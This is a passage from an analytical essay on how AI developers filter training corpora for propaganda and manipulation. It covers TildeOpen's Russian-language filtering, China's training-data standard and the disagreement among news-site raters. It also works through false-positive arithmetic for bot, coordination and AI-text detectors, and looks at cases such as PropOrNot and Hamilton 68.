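| Quality classifier | Whoever picks the examples of good writing | Favours the page that looks more like the examples |

### What TildeOpen's developers removed

TildeOpen is an open 30-billion-parameter model that Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, trained for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how they filtered Russian propaganda out of the model's training corpus. As far as they know, nobody had used such an approach in training a language model before.

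The team first blocked whole domains in every language. They used public lists and their own lists of disinformation sources, and also blocked sites restricted under EU law, among which they include the Pravda network. The EU has prohibited the broadcast and distribution of several Russian state outlets since March 2022, and Latvia's media regulator has restricted further sites. The team describes complying with these bans as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. The obligation is clearest for republishing the material. It is less clear for training a model on an article, which may not count as distributing it.

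The team then examined the remaining Russian text and still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. They sorted the documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that identifies topics by finding words that tend to occur together. They then removed the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which held about 5% of the Russian documents. Russian still supplied 77.5 billion tokens of the corpus, about eight times as many as Latvian.

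They justify this by saying that Russian law has distorted what people write in Russian. Since March 2022, Russians who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison. A December 2022 law widened restrictions on what the state calls LGBT propaganda. Most Russian-language web pages come from inside Russia, so on these subjects they disproportionately give the state's view, whatever Russians privately think. A model trained on all of these pages would present the results of censorship as a consensus. The team kept pages on the same subjects in the other languages because people who write in those languages can disagree in public.

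This is a good argument for distrusting the pages, but it doesn't fit the filter very well. Latent Dirichlet allocation ignores word order, so it treats "Russia attacked Ukraine" and "Ukraine attacked Russia" as identical. It can separate articles about the war from recipes, but it can't reliably separate articles that support the war from articles that oppose it. If the original data included war reporting from Meduza, a Russian-language news outlet that journalists run from exile in Latvia, that reporting would probably have ended up in the same clusters as the propaganda.

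Suppose that 95 of every 100 Russian pages about the war repeat the state's position and five oppose it. Removing all 100 eliminates the state's 19-to-1 advantage, but also the five pages that people took a risk to write. A filter for LGBT subjects would remove a Russian-language advice page for gay teenagers along with the hate speech, so the corpus would contain even less of the writing that Russian law is meant to suppress. A filter for history could remove memoirs of Stalin's labour camps.

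The model can still learn about these subjects from other languages, including 26.6 billion tokens of Ukrainian. Waight and colleagues found that what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in others. It would mostly lack Russian speakers' own discussions of the subjects. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that their "especially heavy and strict filtering" may lose social and cultural nuances, for example from forums. They ran no tests of political bias, partly because suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. It is therefore unclear whether the filter improved the model's answers in Russian. They also don't report how much of the removed text opposed the state, which they could estimate by reading a few hundred of the documents.

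The argument from censorship is about how the pages came to exist. A publisher who faces prison for disagreeing will support the war whether or not the official account is true, so its support is weak evidence. A developer who followed this reasoning would check whether a publisher was within reach of Russian law when it wrote about the war. This would take more work than removing clusters and couldn't always be automated, but it would let the developer keep exiled newspapers without having to agree with them.

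### China's 5% threshold

China's standard for training data instead targets particular messages. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. Before collecting data from a source, which can be a domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. After collecting data, the company repeats the check on it with the same threshold.

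The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy information. Many of the entries would be uncontroversial almost anywhere, such as those on promoting terrorism, discriminating by age or violating someone's privacy. Others depend heavily on the government's point of view, including "harming the national image" and undermining social stability. The standard also lists spreading "false and harmful information" but gives no method for deciding what is false.

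Because the threshold applies to whole sources, a few articles can exclude many others. Suppose a foreign newspaper's website has 1,000 articles, and a reviewer decides that 60 of them, or 6%, harm China's image. The company then can't use the other 940 either, even those on unrelated subjects such as football. If the reviewer had objected to only 40, the newspaper would have passed, and the company would have had to filter out just those 40. After filtering, reviewers check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% have to be acceptable.

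The standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, image and history. Training a model to avoid politics therefore isn't enough. The model is supposed to discuss these subjects after learning from a corpus that excludes much of the criticism. By contrast, TildeOpen's topic filter removes both criticism of a government and support for it.

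It is hard to tell how strictly companies follow the rules. The standard is formally a recommendation, although officials use it when registering AI services. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese developers.

### How far raters agree

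If independent raters reached very different verdicts, the result would depend heavily on which rater a developer chose. The evidence on individual claims is fairly reassuring. *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say* (Fetzer, 2023) reports that Penn State University researchers compared Snopes, PolitiFact and two other fact-checking organisations, and found that they generally agreed on whether claims were true or false. But agreement between two organisations can only be measured on claims that both chose to check. Each may still be biased in which claims it checks, and a developer who matched pages against their verdicts would inherit any such bias.

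Raters agree much more about how to rank whole sites than about where to set a cutoff. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 domains. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would mean that two sets rose and fell together perfectly. When the researchers pooled the ratings, a single underlying score explained about 68% of the variation.

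NewsGuard treats 60 out of 100 as the minimum score for basic credibility. Lin and colleagues converted every set of ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied the same cut-off of 0.60. Of the sites rated by a group of professional fact-checkers, 80% failed, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, a US company. This gap exaggerates the disagreement, because the fact-checkers rated only 60 sites, many of them chosen for being poor, while Ad Fontes rated 283 mostly respectable ones. But different raters can also put the same site on opposite sides of the cut-off.

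| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | Not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With a cut-off of 0.60, a developer would keep Fox News if it used Ad Fontes and drop it if it used any of the other three. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, would stay or go depending on the rater, and the fact-checkers' scores would exclude even the *Chicago Tribune*. Gradually reducing the weight of lower-rated sites would be easier to defend than a cut-off, because it relies on the ranking, which the experts mostly agree on, and a difference of a few points would matter less.

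Agreement among raters also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Lin and colleagues point out that pooling ratings helps cancel individual raters' biases but keeps any bias they all share. They also note that quality varies within every site. Low-rated sites often reprint accurate news agency reports, and a developer who excluded those sites would lose the reports unless another copy remained in the data.

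A larger list still involves these judgements. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines existing assessments of 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries. One source is a ranking of the world's leading universities, and Science Feedback gave all 892 university domains in it the maximum score for that source. This shortcut is sensible for research pages, but a developer who applied it to every page on those domains could also give the maximum score to a student's personal blog.

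### Why a fair rule can fall unevenly

Even if raters were perfect, a content test could remove far more pages from one side of a dispute than from the other. Suppose each side in the mining town has published 1,000 pages, and that 200 of the opponents' pages and 50 of the company's contain a plain falsehood. The test would remove four times as many of the opponents' pages, and the company's share of the remaining pages would rise from 50% to about 54%, even if nobody intended to favor the company.

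Something like this seems to have happened on Twitter. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active users around the 2020 US election, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites before the election, according to a press release by Mosleh (2024), *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*.

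In case whoever rated the news sites was biased against conservatives, Mosleh and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced between left and right. The gap remained. They found similar patterns in seven other datasets that together covered 16 countries. They conclude that the difference in suspensions can't show that Twitter was biased, but they don't conclude that it was unbiased. The users they studied were also unusually political and don't represent conservatives or liberals in general.

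A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used neither expert raters nor site ratings. It used Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to posts. X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Republicans had written about 60% of the posts for which users proposed notes, and about 70% of those whose notes passed this test. If the gap came only from hostile Democrats proposing notes, requiring agreement between users who usually disagree should have reduced it.

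A developer who removes false pages should therefore expect complaints from whichever side loses more, and can't answer them by pointing to equal numbers. Unequal numbers don't prove that the developer was fair either, since a biased test could produce the same split. To check for bias, someone would have to examine samples of each side's removed and kept pages, preferably with reviewers from both sides. Using site ratings makes the removals harder to defend, because it also removes the accurate pages on low-rated sites. If one side publishes more on those sites, it loses more of its true claims as well as its false ones.

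### Fact-checking as a disguise

A developer can't trust a page just because it claims to correct misinformation. War on Fakes, a pro-Kremlin project that appeared around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, used the format of a fact-checking service. An article would quote a claim, label it fake and then present what it called the truth. Many of the claims the project labelled fake were accurate reports of Russian attacks, and it cast doubt on the evidence that Russian forces had killed civilians in Bucha.

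A developer who matched pages against such a project's verdicts would remove accurate reporting and keep the denials. A quality classifier might also give its articles high scores for their tidy explanations. Rating companies and ban lists would probably catch a site like this only after somebody had investigated it.

Almost anyone in a dispute, including the firm behind the Hanover Institute, will say they are correcting misinformation, whether or not they are. In the earlier calculation, that claim would have an L close to 1, so it shouldn't change a reader's odds.

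A developer can learn more from how a fact-checker works. The International Fact-Checking Network, whose members include many of the organisations that Facebook used, asks its members to show their sources, disclose their funding, correct their mistakes and apply the same standard to every side. These requirements mainly concern conduct, so a developer would have reasons to distrust War on Fakes without first settling what happened in Bucha. A member can meet them and still reach wrong verdicts, so the developer would still need to check some verdicts against the original evidence.

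### When a false claim becomes an open question

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, Facebook expanded the list of false claims it would remove. The additions, which it described as "debunked", included the claims that vaccines cause autism and that Covid-19 was "man-made or manufactured". On 26 May, Facebook announced that it would stop removing the claim about the virus's origin, "in light of ongoing investigations".

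The wording covered only claims that the virus was manufactured, although people often describe this as the end of a ban on the laboratory-leak theory. A natural virus could also have escaped from a laboratory. A matching system could easily confuse the two claims, and so might a moderator in a hurry.

The reversal doesn't mean that the claim was true. In June 2025, WHO's advisory group of 27 experts reported that the available evidence pointed towards the virus having spread from animals to humans (WHO, 2025). But WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses, including a laboratory leak, had to remain open because China had not shared important information. In a 2026 commentary, excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's members write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin but that there can be no certainty without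 more data.

The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", presents a laboratory origin as settled. A developer who followed Facebook's list in early 2021 would have removed pages that argued the virus was manufactured, and one who relied on the White House page in 2025 might have removed pages that argued for an animal origin. Both would have treated an open question as closed, and a gap in a training corpus is harder to fix than Facebook's rule was to reverse.

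The same list included the claim that vaccines cause autism, and Facebook's reversal gave no reason to reconsider it. Researchers in several countries had tested that claim thoroughly by comparing very large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and had found no link. Nobody could yet properly test the claim about the origin of the virus, because the most useful evidence included early genetic sequences and laboratory records that outsiders couldn't see.

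Before adding a claim to a list of falsehoods, a developer could therefore ask whether the evidence needed to settle it is available, and whether people with different interests have checked that evidence. The bleach cure and the claim about autism would go on the list. Claims about the origin of Covid-19 would stay off it. Claims about the safety of the town's wells would also stay off until someone independent of both the company and its opponents had tested the water.

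## How often would each kind of test be wrong?

A test that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the pages it flags, because manipulative pages are usually a small minority. The best detectors of AI-written text now wrongly flag very few human texts, but many honest people write with AI too. Tests for coordination and for propaganda techniques make many more mistakes. Published error rates are mostly based on campaigns that somebody has already caught, so they are a poor guide to how the tests perform on campaigns that hide better.

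### Why most flagged pages can be innocent

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 pages on a disputed subject, and 10,000 of them belong to manipulative campaigns. If a test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it flags 8,000 manipulative pages, misses 2,000 (false negatives), and flags 19,800 legitimate pages (false positives). Only 29% of its 27,800 flags are correct.

The ratio L, used earlier for reports about the wells, gives the same answer. Before the test, the odds that a page is manipulative are 1:99. The test is 40 times as likely to flag a manipulative page as a legitimate one (80% divided by 2%), so a flag raises the odds to 40:99, which is a probability of about 29%.

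If the developer cuts the false positive rate to 0.1%, L rises to 800 and 89% of the flags are correct. Catching every manipulative page while still wrongly flagging 2% of the others would raise that share to only 34%. When manipulation is rare, reducing false positives therefore improves the reliability of flags far more than catching the last few campaigns.

How often a flag is correct also depends on the subject, because campaigns write a larger share of the pages on some subjects than on others. With the original test, 82% of flags would be correct if campaigns had written a tenth of the pages, but only 4% if they had written one in a thousand. A filter that works well on the war in Ukraine could therefore do badly on local planning disputes, even if it is just as good at telling the two kinds of page apart.

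Judging whole sites can help a lot or not at all. Suppose the million pages are spread over 50,000 sites with 20 pages each, and campaigns run 500 of the sites. The developer tests every page and flags a site if at least five of its pages fail. If the test's mistakes on different pages are independent, only about two of the 49,500 legitimate sites will be flagged, along with nearly every campaign site.

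A test's mistakes on pages from the same site are rarely independent, though. If it marks pages down for using a cheap hosting company, it will mark down all 20 pages on a site that uses one. In the worst case, a site's pages all pass or all fail, and the developer learns no more from 20 pages than from one.

| What the developer judges | Legitimate items flagged | Manipulative items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
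|---|---|---|---|
| Pages, 2% false positive rate | 19,800 | 8,000 | 29% |
| Pages, 0.1% false positive rate | 990 | 8,000 | 89% |
| Sites, independent mistakes | about 2 | about 500 | over 99% |
| Sites, pages that pass or fail together | 990 | 400 | 29% |

As with site ratings, even a fair verdict on a whole site can be wrong about some of its pages.

### How sure should a developer be before acting?

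The answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a page is manipulative, C_FP the cost of wrongly removing a legitimate page, and C_FN the cost of leaving in a manipulative one. Removing the page has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The developer should remove the page when keeping it would cost more:

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

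which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The harm from a wrong decision varies widely between sites. Suppose a dissident's small website has the only independent reports about a prison. Wrongly removing it may leave the training data with only the government's account, while wrongly keeping it would probably do limited damage because the site is small. A developer who considers the first mistake 19 times as bad as the second should be at least 95% sure the site is manipulative before removing it.

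The threshold is lower for a network that posts the same few articles on hundreds of domains. Removing it by mistake loses little if other sources report the same facts, but keeping it by mistake lets one operator supply a large share of what the model reads on the subject. If wrongly keeping the network is four times as bad as wrongly removing it, the threshold is 20%. A flag that is right 29% of the time would justify removing the network, even though one that is right 89% of the time would not justify removing the dissident's site.

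Partial downweighting lowers the threshold only if it prevents a larger share of a page's potential harm than it loses of the page's potential value. If halving a page's weight halves both, the threshold stays the same. A larger reduction in harm is plausible when a campaign depends on repetition, since a model could still learn a legitimate page's facts from one copy instead of seven.

Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad, and that cutting a page to one copy prevents 60% of the harm from a manipulative page but loses only 10% of the value of a legitimate one. The developer should then cut a page to one copy if its chance of being manipulative, p, is above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or 14%. Removing the last copy would prevent the other 40% of the harm but lose the other 90% of the value, so the developer should do that only if p is above 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. With these invented figures,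 the developer should keep one copy of a page that has a 29% chance of being manipulative and remove a page that has an 89% chance.

### Bots and coordinated accounts

Most measurements of conduct tests come from social media, where platforms have published lists of accounts they caught. In an early warning, *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, then a very popular tool for finding automated Twitter accounts, on 4,134 accounts every day for three months. They chose mostly easy cases, such as self-declared bots and members of the US Congress and the German parliament.

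They then adjusted the mix so that 15% of the accounts were bots, a common estimate for Twitter, and used a strict cut-off from an earlier study. Only 59% of the accounts that Botometer flagged were bots, and it found 20% of the bots. For German politicians mixed with bots, the figures were 24% and 10%. Most of the 27 wrongly flagged politicians whom the researchers examined had been inactive. Scores also changed over time, and 27% of the self-declared bots they had collected crossed the cut-off at least once in the three months.

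These results are out of date, since the makers of Botometer released a better version soon afterwards. But they show that a test with a respectable overall score can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags when bots are rare. The standard measure of how well a test separates two groups, known as AUC, is the chance that the test ranks a random bot above a random human. Botometer scored 0.85 on the full set. Its results at the strict cut-off imply a false positive rate of about 2.5%, and if only 1% of accounts had been bots, fewer than 8% of its flags would have been correct.

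Newer tools look for groups of accounts that act together. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) tested such methods on 26 known influence operations, using seven kinds of activity, such as sharing a link or reposting the same post. They compared how closely in time two accounts acted with what they would expect from independent accounts. Their best result was a median F1 of 0.62, where F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of the operation found, and 1 is perfect. The best earlier method reached 0.39. The 0.62 is generous because the researchers told the method how many accounts from the operation to look for.

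When the researchers pooled all seven kinds of activity, most of the accounts their method picked out were ordinary. The median share belonging to the operation was between 4% and 22%, depending on which kinds of timing they treated as coincidence. The method also found unusually tight groups almost everywhere, including in data where it failed to find the operation. Fans of the same team, or people reacting to the same news, can look like a conspiracy if an investigator only checks whether their activity coincides.

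Iannucci and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Pantè and others re-examined claims that different states had coordinated their operations on Twitter. When the study added ordinary accounts for comparison, it found no statistical evidence of that coordination. A developer investigating a suspicious set of websites should therefore check how often ordinary websites share the same traits.

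Timing can be a useful clue even when a campaign changes its topics and personas. In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on when accounts from four state-linked operations posted, replied and reposted on Twitter. They then applied the models to Reddit accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, without training on any labelled Reddit accounts. The models reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94, while the score for detectors based on the posts' content fell from 0.98 within one platform to 0.81 across the two.

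Most of this success came from the accounts' daily hours, which limits what we can conclude from it. A second operation kept the same working hours, and ordinary offices keep regular hours too. The Reddit test also compared 96 agency accounts with 161 ordinary ones, so more than a third of the accounts were targets. The share on the web is probably far smaller, so a test with the same score could produce mostly false alarms there. Developers would also have less information to use, since many web pages carry only a date.

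Even with a perfect test for coordination, the developer would still have to decide which coordination is manipulative. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have had good results finding coordination but only limited success separating authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful.

### Text written by AI

Detectors of AI-written text have the lowest measured false positive rates of any test discussed here. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tried two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts, including news articles, research abstracts and Reddit posts. Neither flagged any of them as AI-written. But 200 texts are too small a sample for a developer filtering millions. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would still make no mistakes on 200 texts about one time in twenty.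 In the earlier example, 35% of flags would be correct at a rate of 1.5%, compared with 89% at 0.1%.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading language models had near-zero false positive rates when judging who had written a text, based on 9,687 human-written documents. That sample is large enough to detect a rate as low as 0.1%, which would produce about ten mistakes. But all of the documents were in English, and Botometer's trouble with German accounts is a reason not to assume that the result holds in Latvian or Uyghur.

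The rates also depend on what counts as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate was about ten times higher when "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts also counted. A developer might want to count those too, to catch campaigns whose staff edit the model's drafts.

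The same two detectors disagree more on recently published text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero gave 118 of the 1,000 a different label, and in 108 of those cases Pangram's label was AI-written and GPTZero's was human. Nobody knows who wrote each article, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

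False negatives are easier to produce on purpose. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram's high scores for AI-written text largely disappeared after researchers had the text reworked to seem more human. A campaign can rework its text the same way, but a small charity that used a chatbot to tidy its English probably wouldn't think to do this.

Even a detector that never made a mistake about authorship would be a poor test of manipulation. If campaigns used AI for 90% of their pages and everyone else used it for 30%, a perfect detector would flag 9,000 manipulative pages and 297,000 legitimate ones out of the million, so about 3% of the flagged pages would come from campaigns. The detectors probably classified the Hanover Institute's reports correctly as AI-written, but that didn't show whether anyone had hidden anything.

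### Propaganda techniques

Another approach is to have a model look for rhetorical techniques common in propaganda, such as name-calling, appeals to fear and flag-waving. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) gives results for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, on six techniques with four styles of prompt. At most 32% of its flags for a technique were correct, and it found at most 37% of the passages that used one. For appeals to fear, only 2% to 5% of its flags were correct, depending on the prompt. Two specialised models from 2020 did much better, with F1 scores from 0.32 to 0.80 on the same techniques, while Claude's never reached 0.30.

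Current models would very likely do much better, but it is hard to say how much. Researchers often reuse a public set of news articles from a 2020 competition, and *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) warns that language models may have seen that test data in pretraining, so a high score could partly reflect memory.

The main problem for a developer is that these techniques are also normal in open advocacy, and better scores wouldn't change that. The residents who oppose the lithium mine may well call the company greedy and describe poisoned children, while the company's page, written by professionals, might contain no loaded language. A perfect detector of emotional rhetoric would then flag the residents' writing and pass the text from the public relations firm that invented a neighbourhood group.

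### PropOrNot's list

Two projects from around the time of the 2016 US election show how false positives arise when people apply such tests to real speakers. In November 2016 an anonymous group called PropOrNot published a list of more than 200 websites that it said reliably echoed Russian propaganda. The Washington Post featured the group's findings prominently in a story on 24 November.

The list included the Russian state-run outlets RT and Sputnik. The Intercept (2016) pointed out that it also included the Drudge Report, the left-wing sites Truthout, Truthdig and Black Agenda Report, the financial blog Naked Capitalism and the libertarian site Antiwar.com. On 7 December the Post added an editor's note saying it did not vouch for PropOrNot's findings about any individual outlet. Beaujon's *Washington Post Appends Editor's Note to Russian Propaganda Story* quotes the note and other journalists'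 criticism that PropOrNot's methods were messy and nearly impossible to verify. CJR's *Washington Post fake news story blurs the definition of fake news* (2016) faulted the newspaper for repeating the claims as fact.

PropOrNot described its criteria as "behavioral", according to Black (2016), a hostile commentator who knew Naked Capitalism well. PropOrNot wrote in *An Initial Set of Sites That Reliably Echo Russian Propaganda* (2016) that it looked for sites that consistently and uncritically repeated Russian state media and sent readers to those state outlets. The group considered it largely irrelevant whether a site was a paid proxy, a true believer or an opportunist.

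Checking whether a site repeats an argument tests what its pages say, though it sounds like a test of conduct. A site that opposed US policy in Syria for its own reasons could look much like one that took instructions from Moscow. PropOrNot set aside motive and payment, the evidence that could have distinguished the two.

PropOrNot offered to remove from its list any outlet whose operators understood that Putin's Russia was a "brutal authoritarian kleptocracy" and resolved to help do something about it, so an operator could get off the list by adopting a political opinion. After talks with their operators, the group soon removed five sites, including the left-wing magazine CounterPunch and nutritionfacts.org.

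PropOrNot defended the list by saying that it wasn't calling for censorship or accusing anyone of knowing wrongdoing, and that readers should be able to see which outlets consistently leaned towards Russia. The list may have been right about some of the less obvious sites. But the group stayed anonymous and did not describe all its methods, so outsiders couldn't tell which entries were based on strong evidence.

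### The Hamilton 68 dashboard

Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard that showed which topics and links were popular among roughly 600 Twitter accounts. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the US think tank German Marshall Fund, ran it from August 2017 to December 2018. Many news organisations used it for stories about what Russian bots were promoting that day. The Alliance never published the list of accounts.

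Twitter worked out the list from the dashboard's data requests. In 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal emails about it in Racket News and called the project a scam. Of the 644 accounts, 36 were registered in Russia. Twitter's staff concluded that most of the rest belonged to "legitimate people", largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Yoel Roth, then a senior member of Twitter's safety team, wrote that the dashboard falsely accused "a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots".

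The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied that it had never claimed to be tracking Russian bots. An algorithm had picked the most influential accounts in networks that engaged, "wittingly or unwittingly", with Russian media and influence operations. The team had not reviewed each account because it wanted to study the network as a whole. It had said publicly that some of the accounts belonged to real users and many were outside Russia. It blamed journalists and politicians for ignoring these warnings, and said it had corrected some false stories itself.

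Much of this reply is fair. The number of accounts registered in Russia is also a weak measure of error, since Russian operatives often posed as Americans. But an earlier publication by the Alliance for Securing Democracy described the accounts as "connected to Kremlin influence operations", without the qualification. A reader could easily take that to mean that the Kremlin was involved with them.

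The dispute makes it impossible to give Hamilton 68 a single error rate, because the rate depends on what the label meant. Many of the accounts may have belonged to a network that spreads Russian state material, but most apparently weren't Russian operatives. A developer who used such a list to remove pages would remove the writing of people who had spread the material unwittingly along with that of operatives.

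### Campaigns that nobody has caught

To measure a test's errors, researchers need examples they already know to be manipulative or legitimate. The manipulative ones usually come from campaigns that a platform, journalist or government has exposed. Campaigns that were never exposed are missing from the manipulative examples, and some of their content may be among the legitimate ones.

Iannucci and colleagues found that the methods that made the least allowance for people's ordinary habits were the best at finding the known operations, which suggests that those operations didn't blend in with normal activity. Twitter may have caught only the ones that were easy to catch. The way researchers collected the ordinary accounts could also have made them look more different from the operations' accounts than they are.

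*Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), which introduced the data for those 26 operations, describes the opposite mistake. The accounts treated as ordinary may include some that a spammer coordinated to promote cryptocurrency. If a detector correctly flags them, the evaluation counts them as false positives.

The result can be misleading. Suppose half of the 10,000 manipulative pages come from known campaigns and half from undiscovered ones. A test catches 90% of the pages from known campaigns and 30% of those from undiscovered ones, and it wrongly flags 990 legitimate pages.

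| | What researchers would measure | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative pages caught | 4,500 of 5,000 (90%) | 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) |
| Correct flags | 4,500 of 6,990 (64%) | 6,000 of 6,990 (86%) |

The researchers would greatly overestimate both how much manipulation the test caught and how many innocent pages it wrongly flagged. They could also make the test worse by adjusting it to ignore the 1,500 pages from undiscovered campaigns.

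A developer could investigate a random sample of pages instead of relying on known campaigns. This works well for checking flagged pages, but finding missed ones this way takes a lot of work. In the first example, the test missed 2,000 manipulative pages among the 972,200 it didn't flag, so investigators would find at most about two in every thousand they examined. They could also fail to recognise the manipulative pages they did examine. Anyone who checked the glyphosate review published in 2000 before Monsanto's emails came out would probably have labelled it legitimate.

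Researchers could also build fake campaigns and see whether a test finds them. They would know the right answers, but only for the tricks they had thought of. Some tests can't be set up properly without known examples. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers choose how close in time two actions must be to count as coordinated by trying different values on labelled data, which doesn't exist for a new operation.

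### Lost speakers and lost claims

Two tests with the same error rate can do very different damage. Suppose 50 independent websites correctly report that the town's wells are unsafe. A conduct test with a 2% false positive rate would, on average, wrongly remove one of them, perhaps because it shares a server with spammers. The model could still learn about the wells from the other 49, but it would lose all of the removed site's pages, including those on other subjects.

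A content test is more likely to fail on all 50 websites at once. If the developer's list of falsehoods wrongly includes the claim that the wells are unsafe, the test removes every page that makes it. If the chance of such a mistake is 2%, the average loss is still one website, but there is a 2% chance of losing the claim altogether. Facebook's rule about a manufactured virus followed this pattern because it applied to everyone who made the claim, whatever their evidence.

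A conduct test's errors can also be concentrated in particular groups. PropOrNot's list included sites from the left and the right, many of them critical of US foreign policy, and Botometer did worse on German politicians than on American ones. If a conduct test wrongly flags mostly one kind of speaker, it can remove most of a viewpoint even though it doesn't evaluate claims. A developer should check which groups the false positives come from as well as how many there are.

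Flagging a page only if it fails both kinds of test would reduce false positives. If each test catches 80% of manipulative pages and wrongly flags 2% of other pages, and their mistakes are independent, the two together wrongly flag only 0.04% and still catch 64%. Of the pages that both flag, 94% are manipulative. But the developer would again need someone to decide which claims are false, and would miss covert campaigns whose claims are true.

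A study of posts about the war in Gaza suggests why some developers might accept that. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) identified 178 coordinated accounts that had shared misleading posts 237 times in total, but 147 of them had done so only once. In simulations of removing accounts, a platform could target the worst ones effectively only if it already knew which posts were misleading, and evidence of coordination alone didn't identify them.

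### One mistake in many corpora

If five developers judge a legitimate site independently, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly removing it, the chance that all five remove it is about three in a billion. If they all use one shared list with the same error rate, the chance is 2%. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the shared list makes it far more likely that the site's writing will be missing from all five developers' models.

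Developers already rely on outside lists for some purposes. OpenAI uses a US government list of piracy markets, and TildeOpen's developers used public lists of disinformation sites. Few developers publish their full blocklists, so outsiders can't tell how much they overlap. Overlap can be misleading. For example, many newsrooms drew on Hamilton 68's hidden list, and their stories could look like separate confirmations of the same threat.

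Combining lists helps only if their makers worked independently. Hearing Voices' *Unreliable News Sites*, an index for journalists and researchers, pooled lists from sources including PolitiFact, Snopes and a university project. If one list had borrowed an entry from another, a site could appear on both because of a single judgement. The index's makers also planned to add new sites automatically by matching account numbers and server addresses. This would catch operators who change their domain names, but one wrong entry could also add unrelated sites on the same server.

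A copy of a list can also keep errors that have been corrected in the original. PropOrNot removed its first five sites within about two weeks. A developer who copied the list before then and never updated it would have excluded those sites from every later corpus, even if their operators had successfully appealed the original listing.

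## Who may make this decision, and under what rules?

A private developer in the United States can probably filter its training corpus however it likes without breaking free-speech law, because that law restrains governments, not companies. Even if the filtering is legal, the people who use the developer's models have more reason to accept it if the developer applies one published rule to every side, lets site owners challenge mistakes and reports what it removed. California and the EU both have disclosure laws for training data, but neither requires all three of these practices.

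### Where viewpoint neutrality comes from

A viewpoint-neutral criterion is a test that someone can apply without deciding which side of a dispute is right. The idea comes largely from US constitutional law, which distinguishes rules about a subject from rules about a stance. Courts sometimes allow a city to refuse all political posters on its buses, which is a rule about a subject, but they almost never allow it to refuse only posters that criticise the mayor, which is a rule about a stance.

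In *Rosenberger v. Rector and Visitors of University of Virginia* (1995), the Supreme Court considered a state university that paid the printing costs of many student publications but refused to pay for one with a Christian outlook. According to the First Amendment encyclopedia of Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU), the University of Virginia argued that it could discriminate because it was funding the forum. It lost five to four. The dissenters thought its rule was neutral because it excluded atheist publications as well as religious ones. Justice Anthony Kennedy replied for the majority that silencing several views on a question also skews the debate.

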